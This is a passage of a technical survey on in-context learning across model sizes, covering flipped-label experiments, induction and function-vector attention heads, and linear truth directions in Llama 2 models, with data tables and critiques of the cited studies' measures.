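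GPT-3 is the clearest exception to the rule that larger models follow flipped labels. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, far more than PaLM-62B, but its accuracy fell only to about chance when all the labels were flipped. Lu and colleagues count all GPT-3 models as "small" because the models behave alike in this test. This makes the claim about scale partly circular, since they classify models as small using the behaviour that size is supposed to explain. On duplicate questions and textual entailment, the largest GPT-3 was near chance even with correct labels, so it had no successful performance for flipped labels to reverse.

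Size also had no steady effect in a test without natural language. The models had to work out from examples whether a new point, given as several numerical coordinates, lay above or below a hidden threshold. With 16 coordinates, the largest Codex model beat chance by 19 percentage points and the smaller ones by no more than 9, but size made little difference among the PaLM models. Lu and colleagues inferred that the ability came from some other factor in how Codex was scaled up.

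Training can change how much a model relies on its semantic prior or on the examples in the prompt, even when the number of parameters stays fixed. When all the labels were flipped, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance on average, and each stayed closer to the true labels than the PaLM model of the same size on every dataset tested. Instruction tuning had not damaged the ability to learn from examples, since Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM-8B when the labels were "foo" and "bar", almost as high as PaLM-62B. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning strengthens both this ability and the semantic prior, but the prior more. This may not be true of every form of instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002 belongs to a family trained to follow instructions and still fell to 22.5% with flipped labels.

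Further training can also shift a model back towards following the examples in its prompt. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM models on prompts that had no instructions and used arbitrary symbols in place of the label words. They drew the prompts from 22 datasets and chose each label at random from about 30,000 numbers, words and combinations of letters. A model can do well on such prompts only by learning from the examples how inputs map to labels.

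They then flipped the labels on datasets the models had not seen in training. This time they also flipped the correct answers, so a high score means a model follows the flips. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion model and 34.0 for the 540-billion model, although the training included no flipped labels. The tuned models did about as well as the original PaLM models or better.

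The tuned models were much better than chance on some datasets, but not significantly better on average. Tuning also made the smallest model less accurate on ordinary prompts. With instructions and meaningful labels, its average accuracy across 11 tasks fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, which Wei and colleagues suggest may be because tuning overrode some of its prior knowledge. When they withheld both instructions and meaningful labels, a short period of tuning raised its accuracy from 44.2% to 52.8%, above the 50.5% scored by the untuned 62-billion-parameter model, which is nearly eight times larger.

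### Small open models

These results do not show how small, freely downloadable models behave. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight of them, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight classification tasks. The prompts contained up to eight examples, with either all labels correct or all labels flipped.

The study's main result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition, follows from how the rate is defined, so it doesn't support Krishna Kumar's conclusion that models of this size cannot learn reversed labels from a few examples. Under flipped examples, a prediction counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label. No answer can match both, because the study moves every label to a different class, such as "positive" to "negative", including in the tasks with three or four classes. Even a model that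 followed the flipped labels perfectly would have an override rate of zero.

With eight flipped examples, 52.6% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's predictions on one set of film reviews (SST-2) followed the flipped labels, as did 51.6% on another (IMDB). These figures are close to chance, but they still show a large effect, because the flipped examples pulled the answers away from the model's prior about half the time. With correctly labelled examples, the model scored above 92% on both sets. A model that could not override its prior at all would have kept giving the true label near 90% of the time, even with flipped examples.

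Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is only one of the eight models. The table shows the accuracy of five of them on SST-2, measured against the true labels. A lower score in the last three columns therefore means the model followed the flipped labels more often.

| Model | No examples | 8 correct | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 48.9% | 84.2% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
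| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1% | 90.7% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6% | 93.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 90.5% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4% | 92.5% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |

Given eight flipped examples, the base Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, overrode its prior and followed the flipped labels 62.6% of the time. With correct labels, its accuracy was above 91%, within about a point of its instruction-tuned version and Gemma-3-12B. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, the weight on the prior would be 0.35 for the base Llama model, 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version and 0.65 for Gemma-3-12B. By these estimates, the three models rely on their priors to quite different degrees despite their similar accuracy with correct labels, and the largest relies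 on its prior most.

The two Llama models have the same number of parameters, so scale cannot explain the difference between them. The base version followed the flipped labels more than the other on four of the five two-class tasks, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding for PaLM. The Gemma models show no steady trend with size. On both SST-2 and IMDB, the 4-billion-parameter model kept to the true labels more than either the smaller or the larger one.

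Accuracy in most of these models was still falling at the largest number of examples tested. Lu and colleagues used four times as many, 32 examples for a two-class task, so the two studies do not establish different limits for small models. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify each review as positive or negative. A model that keeps to the true label may be following that instruction or may be influenced by the label words, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

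Other small models have followed flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compares transformers with state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention, and with hybrids of the two. All the models, including a hybrid with 1.2 billion parameters and a state-space model with 1.3 billion, learned flipped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech. Models with attention gained most from additional examples.

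### Recognising a task and learning one

When labels are flipped, the two routes lead to different answers. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the routes separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In the first, which they call task recognition, the model infers the task from the examples and applies what it already knows. In the second, task learning, it learns a new mapping from texts to labels.

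The experiments used three kinds of prompt. The first had correct labels, so models could use both task recognition and task learning. The second kept the ordinary label words but assigned them at random, so only task recognition could help. The third left out the task description and replaced the labels with abstract characters such as 0 and 1, using a new random mapping for each prompt, so only task learning could help. The experiments covered 16 datasets and models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

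With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same across model sizes. Even the smallest GPT-3 model was around 10 points above the baseline with eight examples. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with model size and the number of examples, and more steeply for sentiment than for entailment. The two largest models from the GPT-3 and OPT families needed only 16 examples to do as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. These results support the idea that small models mostly recognise tasks, while larger ones can also learn them.

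The random-label results also show that a fixed weight w is too simple. In the earlier illustration, a model with w = 0.16 would be right only about 56% of the time with random labels, because it would usually follow examples that contain no pattern. If w simply fell as models grew, their accuracy with random labels should fall too, but Pan and colleagues saw no such drop. The balance may depend on the prompt, with a large model relying on its prior when the examples are inconsistent. Stronger priors in larger models could also offset a lower w.

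The two studies had different results for the largest GPT-3 model. Pan and colleagues found that it was one of the best at learning abstract labels, while Lu and colleagues found that on many tasks it lost more accuracy than any smaller GPT-3 model when the labels became "foo" and "bar". The studies used different datasets, prompts and labels, and Pan and colleagues found that numbers and letters worked better as labels than symbols such as "@". The size at which a model appears to start learning labels from the prompt therefore depends on the test.

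The term "task learning" also describes a behaviour rather than a mechanism. Pan and colleagues note that a model might succeed with abstract labels by relating the pattern in the examples to a concept it learned in pretraining, which would be a more advanced kind of task recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

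### A theory of larger models and noise

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* that a small model has room only for the most important features of its input, while a large one also uses less important features and is therefore more easily misled by noise. They prove this for two very simplified transformers.

The first transformer has a single linear attention head and predicts a number from M examples. Its size is the rank r of the matrix that compares inputs, which is the number of independent directions the head can use. The best solution of rank r keeps the r directions along which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. Suppose that the smaller model's directions already contain everything relevant to the task. If pretraining used long enough prompts, a larger model of rank r′ then has an additional error of about

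(r′ − r)/M × (S + σ²)

where S is the strength of the useful signal and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. For instance, with 16 examples and S = 1, going from rank 4 to rank 12 adds an error of 0.5 when the labels are exact and 1.0 when σ² = 1. The extra directions contribute nothing useful, and with a limited number of examples they let in random variation.

The second transformer has several heads, whose number represents model size, and decides whether two hidden features of the input have the same sign. If there are eight features and pretraining rarely involves any except the first two, the best small model has four heads and uses only those two features. The best large model has eight heads, including the same four, and uses all eight features. On a task that needs only the first two, both models pick up the signal, but the average squared size of the noise is half as large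 in the small model. In this theory, the larger model keeps the smaller model's mechanism and adds to it.

The theory fits occasional wrong labels better than a complete reversal. In the regression case, Shi and colleagues treat label errors as random and equally likely to be too high or too low, but flipping every label is a consistent change. The first transformer's prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing them all reverses the prediction at every rank. In the second transformer, each head has a partner with the opposite sign, so the effects of the reversal cancel out and the answer stays the same at every size. Neither model becomes more likely to follow a complete flip as it grows, and neither includes label words with a prior meaning that the examples would have to override.

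Shi and colleagues also ran flipped-label tests on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using five two-class tasks and 16 examples per prompt. The larger models lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels grew. This happened in the chat versions, and the effect was similar or stronger in the base models. So the size effect appears in another model family, and instruction tuning does not always remove it.

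Shi and colleagues looked for the proposed cause by inserting an irrelevant sentence into prompts and measuring attention in the final layer. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the relevant text, while Llama 2 70B attended to both the relevant text and the inserted sentence. This matches the theory's prediction about distraction but provides little evidence about label words. They also did not intervene on the attention to see whether the answers changed.

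### Separating the two contributions

Accuracy records only which label scored higher, whereas the margin between the two scores also shows how much higher. Suppose the word meanings and the examples each contribute to this margin and their contributions add. Both favour the true label when the labels are ordinary, but the examples favour the other label when the labels are flipped. If the margin in favour of the true label is 5 on an ordinary prompt and −1 on the matching flipped one, the word meanings contribute half the sum, which is 2, and the examples half the difference, which is 3.

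*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses pairs of ordinary and flipped prompts to divide the margin this way for Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It also measures which attention heads carry the part that follows the examples, and reports that this group of heads grows with the models' tendency to follow flipped labels.

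## Do different attention heads carry in-context learning in larger models?

Flipped-label tests suggest that larger models often give more weight to the examples in a prompt, but they do not show which parts of the network are responsible. Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head as candidates: induction heads, and function-vector heads, which pass on a compact summary of the task. They disagree about how much each kind contributes and whether that changes with model size.

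### How an induction head works

An induction head completes a sequence A B … A with B, as in the "Mr D urs ley" example. It relies on a previous-token head, which records at B's position that the preceding token was A. The induction head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every earlier position, and it attends most where the two match. The record lets the key at B encode "preceded by A", which matches the query at the second A.

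The rule works for any two tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training, so researchers can test for it on random text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls a head an induction head if, when a random sequence repeats, the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and its output raises the score of that following token.

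Two heads can pass this test and still work differently. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a second method, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first A to the second A, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one to reach B. Their own models could not use this method because those models do not add position information to the residual stream. The two methods are different algorithms when described in detail, but the difference comes from the models' architecture rather than their size.

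### How a function-vector head works

Literal copying cannot complete a prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", because the answer, "slow", appears nowhere in it. The model has to work out from the examples that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a small set of heads that carry this information, using a form of activation patching:

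1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts, replaced one head's output with its average from the first step, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

The function-vector heads are those that produce the largest rise, averaged over many tasks. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues used the top 10 of 448 heads. The function vector for task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task,

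v(t) = ā(1,t) + ā(2,t) + … + ā(10,t)

where ā(i,t) is the average output of head i. They then added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
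| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model answers correctly after ten ordinary examples. The vector for opposites also worked in running text. After the words 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

Adding the vector in a late layer had much less effect, so the vector seems to trigger a computation in later layers rather than contain the answer. Models from 6 to 70 billion parameters can evidently use such a vector, but this does not show how much they rely on it when given ordinary examples, or how much induction heads contribute at the same time.

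### The early case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. Their measure of in-context learning was how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The measure, which later work calls the token-loss difference, is

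D = L(50) − L(500)

where L(50) and L(500) are the average losses at the 50th and 500th tokens.

In every model with more than one layer, D rose abruptly early in training, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 natural-logarithm units (nats), and then stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. In one-layer models, which have no earlier layer to hold a previous-token head, D never rose much. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a token's key could include the key of the token before it, D rose in one-layer models too, and it rose earlier than before in deeper ones.

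The strongest evidence came from small models that have attention heads but no MLPs, where ablating the induction heads removed almost all of D. Olsson and colleagues rated this as strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models. They rated the evidence as medium for small models with MLPs, where in-context learning could also come from interactions between heads and MLPs. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, where the claim rested on correlation.

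Olsson and colleagues give other possible explanations for that correlation. The rise in D might mark the point at which a network learns to combine its layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. Larger models also have room for other combinations of heads, which could together contribute more than induction heads above some size. And the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints for large models, so two events could appear simultaneous when they were not.

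Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One passed the random-text test, and in a passage given in English, French and German, it also attended to the earlier word whose translation came next. Another was tested on invented lines such as "purple frog: 2", in which the number depended on the kinds of words before it. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same kinds of words. These examples make it plausible that induction heads contribute to abstract tasks in large models, but they do not show how much.

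### Removing each kind of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head directly in 12 models. These were seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion, and Llama 2 7B.

The researchers gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they gave the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how much of the head's attention went from each repeated token to the token after its first occurrence. The function-vector score was the rise in the correct answer's probability from the procedure of Todd and colleagues. The full set of 45 tasks included translation, sentiment and word-pair tasks. The researchers used 26 of them to calculate the function-vector score and the other 19 to measure few-shot accuracy, the share of correct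 answers after ten worked examples.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models the two groups did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. However, a typical function-vector head still had a higher induction score than about 90 to 95% of all heads, and the reverse also held. Removing heads of one kind could therefore damage the other. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by keeping the top function-vector heads in place whenever they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They removed 1 to 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the tasks.

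Without this protection, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. The loss was greater for function-vector heads, especially in larger models. With the protection in place, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it severely. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had similar effects.

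This may explain why earlier studies reached a different conclusion. Yin and Steinhardt cite Bansal and colleagues (2023), who studied a 66-billion-parameter model, and Crosbie and Shutova (2024). In both studies, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy, possibly because some of those heads also scored high as function-vector heads.

The trend with size is harder to interpret than the result for any one model. Pythia-70M has 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, while Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads and a top 2% of about 20. Protecting the top 2% therefore separates the two kinds of head less thoroughly in the smallest model. Pythia-70M is also unlikely to do these tasks as well as Pythia-6.9B, so its accuracy has less room to fall. Part of the widening gap may come from larger models being better at the tasks, not from a change in which heads carry in-context learning.

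Removing a group of heads can have little effect even when the individual heads matter, because their effects can cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads that respond to the example labels in Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using tasks where the model must infer a hidden rule about pairs of numbers. Some heads supported the correct answer and others suppressed it. On one task in the 410-million model, removing the supporters lowered the correct answer's log-probability advantage by 0.25 nats, and removing the suppressors raised it by 0.29. Removing both had almost no net effect. Nobody has shown that induction heads cancel out like this in few-shot tasks, but Yin and Steinhardt's group ablations could not detect it if they did.

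### Why the measure matters

Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations using the token-loss difference D and got nearly the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, D depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, ablating either kind affected D no more than ablating random heads.

The two measures capture different behaviours. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so a model that has already seen "Dursley" can predict the name's later tokens by copying. In a few-shot prompt for opposites or capitals, the model has to apply a relation to a new word, and copying from the examples usually gives a wrong answer. Much of the difference between Olsson and colleagues' results in small models and Yin and Steinhardt's in larger ones comes from what each team measured, so the comparison does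 not by itself show that large models replaced one mechanism with another.

The arithmetic of D adds a complication. If removing some heads raises the loss by r(50) at the 50th token and r(500) at the 500th, D changes by

r(50) − r(500)

D measures only how much prediction improves from early to late tokens. If removing a head harms both equally, D doesn't change, so the head can look unimportant even though the model needs it throughout the text. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern for function-vector heads in models built to a 3-billion-parameter design. After the first few tokens, the harm from removing these heads levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position. In their standard model, function-vector heads still mattered more for predicting late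 tokens, even though D depended more on induction heads.

### Heads that change during training

The two kinds of head also appear at different times during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads emerged and kept rising long after the induction heads' scores had levelled off.

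Many of the heads that ended as strong function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head showed the reverse change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone, a simpler method that training later replaces with a better one. They also consider that these heads might do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention spreads over more kinds of pattern. They think this less likely, because function-vector heads with low induction scores are important too.

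Some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, so the stepping-stone account cannot explain all of them. To test the account, researchers would have to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form. The account also affects comparisons across size, because a smaller model that relies more on induction might have reached an earlier stage of the same development. The Pythia models all train on the same amount of text, but Tigges and colleagues found that they do not all learn at the same pace.

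### Copying tokens and copying concepts

The induction score uses random tokens, so it picks out heads that copy literally. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models also have "concept induction heads", which copy whole words or names as units of meaning. They studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia-6.9B.

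When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", tokenized as "window", "p" and "ane", a token induction head attends to "window", the next token to copy. A concept induction head attends to "ane", the word's last token, where the residual stream is more likely to hold the whole word's meaning. Feucht and colleagues identified concept heads by patching one head at a time and checking whether this raised the probability of a word's second token before the model had produced the first. The rankings of token heads and concept heads had little overlap.

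In Llama 2 7B, removing the concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and opposites but left literal copying intact. Removing the token heads left the model unable to copy nonsense but still able to translate. The model could still copy lists of English words after either removal, because either set of heads was enough by itself. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased sentences it had been asked to repeat, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". The results were similar in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, but removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia.

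Concept heads and function-vector heads have different roles, although in both Llama models the same head ranks first on both scores. Feucht and colleagues separated the roles by patching head outputs between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B. When they inserted concept-head outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model translated the Spanish word into Chinese. When they inserted function-vector outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the original German word into English. Concept heads therefore supply what to translate, while function-vector heads supply the task, including the output language.

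Yin and Steinhardt's result for larger models is therefore about literal induction, since they would not count a concept head with a low score on random tokens as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues proposed a broader form of induction, in which a head matches similar items as well as identical ones, and that idea remains open. Feucht and colleagues' models are all about the same size, so their results do not show whether the concept route becomes more important in larger models.

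Other studies divide the heads' roles differently. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate heads for recognising a task and for learning a new mapping, which Pan and colleagues had distinguished by behaviour. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies addition problems whose answers are all off by one. In several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it reports late-layer heads that resemble induction heads but carry a function instead of a token.

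### A replacement or a change in weight?

The evidence suggests that small and large models use both induction heads and function-vector heads, but rely on them to different degrees. Yin and Steinhardt found similar induction scores at all sizes, and the larger models still used induction heads to improve their predictions over the course of a text. Removing function-vector heads lowers few-shot accuracy in small models as well as large ones. For few-shot tasks, the balance seems to shift towards function-vector heads somewhere between 70 million and a few billion parameters.

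Pythia-70M, the smallest model, is the best candidate for a real replacement. Its function-vector scores are very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest it may be too small to develop function-vector heads. But Llama 2 7B also has very low scores, which size cannot explain. Function-vector scores show no clear trend with size across the 12 models, so higher scores are not the reason that ablating these heads has a larger effect in larger models.

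Differences in the width of attention heads may explain some of the variation. The highest function-vector scores were in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, whose heads produce vectors of 256 and 128 numbers, compared with 64 to 80 in most models of similar size. Adding a function vector restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia-2.8B, whose heads produce vectors of only 80 numbers. Yin and Steinhardt regard these results as preliminary evidence that wider heads make function vectors stronger. Wang's ablations fit this idea, since removing the supporting and suppressing heads together had the largest effect on both tasks in Pythia-1B, even though Pythia-1.4B is larger.

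Model family can also matter more than size. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The vectors did not enable any of the Gemma models to do a task without examples.

Training can change how much a model relies on induction heads, even when the final size stays the same. Kapl and colleagues trained one 36-layer model in the usual way and grew another from four layers to 36 by repeatedly copying blocks of layers. They trained both on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer model. When the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown model than in the standard one.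 In both models, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance.

The comparison is incomplete for models much larger than these. Yin and Steinhardt ran ablations only on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Todd and colleagues showed that function vectors work in a 70-billion-parameter model, but they did not measure what its induction heads contribute to the same answers.

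## Are truth and sentiment represented more simply in larger models?

The studies of induction heads and function-vector heads compare which parts of a network perform a task. Models of different sizes may also represent the same information in different forms. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made the influential claim that language models of sufficient size represent the truth of a statement along a single direction in activation space. Their evidence came from the three Llama 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

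### What "more linear" could mean

The claim that truth is more linear in a larger model could mean at least three things. The weakest is that a flat boundary separates true from false statements within one dataset. A probe can find such a boundary for reasons unrelated to truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on 1,116 statements about cities, using a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). With more dimensions than statements, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its score on new statements is informative. Larger models usually have wider residual streams, which makes such a fit even easier.

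Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked whether probes' scores on new statements depend on what the model learned in training. They measured the scores by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round scores 0. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe scored 1.0 in Llama-3.1-8B. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the same probes scored 0.50 to 0.58, so the high scores did depend on training.

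A stronger meaning is that one direction works across datasets, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also separates true from false statements about Spanish words. The strongest is that the model uses the direction to produce its output. Transfer alone does not show this, but researchers can test it by moving activations along the direction and checking whether the output changes.

### Three sizes of Llama 2

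Marks and Tegmark wrote short statements that leave little room for dispute, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other datasets contained translations of Spanish words, statements with "not" inserted, or pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or".

The negated statements help separate truth from plausibility. The log probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to a statement about cities correlates with its truth at 0.85 for plain statements, but at −0.63 for negated ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns the highest probability of any country to "France", which would make the statement false.

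Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find where the models store the information. They ran a prompt ending with the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada", then inserted its activations one at a time into a run of the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". Inserting activations from the end of the statement, including those at the full stop, shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The rest of the study examines these activations.

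They then plotted these activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The plots for number comparisons differed between the three sizes:

- In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".
- In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but "larger than" and "smaller than" statements did so in opposite directions.
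- In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated in the same direction.

We would expect the 13B pattern from a model that represents which number is larger but has not yet combined this with the wording. Let g be +1 if the first number is larger and −1 if it is smaller, and let r be +1 for "larger than" and −1 for "smaller than". The statement is true when g × r = 1. A direction that represents g therefore classifies true and false "larger than" statements correctly but swaps true and false for "smaller than" statements. No weighted sum of g and r equals their product, so a model needs a nonlinear step before it has a direction for truth.

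Marks and Tegmark suggest a similar explanation for statements about cities. A model might first represent whether two names are closely associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. This association correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

However, Marks and Tegmark also found a similar sequence within one model. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite for plain and negated statements. The two directions were at right angles in later layers, and lined up in layers after that. A contrast between two models at one layer each could therefore mean that the larger one was further through this sequence by that layer, although they say that their plots looked much the same across a broad range of middle layers.

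The 7B result has a simpler weakness, which also affected the plots for number comparisons in Qwen, Llama and Gemma. A truth direction would not appear if it accounted for less variation than the word "eighty" did. Researchers need probes to find out whether the 7B model has a truth direction.

### Reading the direction with a probe

The usual linear probe is logistic regression, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. Marks and Tegmark also used a simpler one, the difference-in-means probe, which they call mass-mean probing. Its direction runs from the average activation for false statements, μ⁻, to the average for true ones, μ⁺:

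θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

For a new activation x, measured from the dataset's mean, the estimated probability that the statement is true is

p(x) = σ(θᵀx)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, the probe uses σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x) instead. The matrix Σ records how activations vary within each class, and its inverse corrects for other features that overlap with truth.

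Logistic regression and the difference between class means can give different directions even when both classify well. Suppose activations have two coordinates, truth adds t = ±1 to the first, and an unrelated feature adds f to both. The activation is then (t + f, f). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers t exactly, so logistic regression tends towards the direction (1, −1). The difference between the class means is (2, 0), because f averages out. Truth moves the activation along this second direction, which lies 45 degrees from the better classifier.

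When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others, average accuracy was higher in the larger models. In both the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on the two kinds of number comparison scored above 95% on Spanish translations, regardless of the probing technique. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as we would expect if this cancels out features such as close association.

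In the 7B model, difference-in-means probes did worse than both logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, a method that finds a direction without true/false labels. In the larger models, all three did about equally well. The 7B model therefore seems to mix information about truth with other features more than the larger models do, though it may still have a truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether these directions only reflect how plausible a text is. They trained a probe on passages that ended in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. The probe did well on Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where the two are negatively correlated. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

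### Does the model use the direction?

To test this, Marks and Tegmark gave the models two labelled statements about Spanish translations and a third to label as "TRUE" or "FALSE". They shifted the activations at the end of the third statement along a probe's direction, by the distance that would turn the average false statement into the average true one.

Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The effect of the shift on false statements is

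(D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. If D were −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a shift that raised D for the false statements to 0.3 would have an effect of 0.75. The effect on true statements is calculated the same way in reverse.

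| Probe trained on | Type of probe | False to true, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 13B | True to false, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
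| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

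The 70B model seems to use its truth direction far more than the 13B model does when the direction is found by logistic regression. The effect on false statements, averaged over the four sets of true and false statements, rises from 0.20 in the 13B model to 0.58 in the 70B model. With difference in means, the average is nearly the same in both models (0.65 and 0.68), and the effect for the probe trained on cities alone falls from 0.77 to 0.58. Much of the apparent size trend must therefore come from logistic regression finding a less effective direction in the 13B model.

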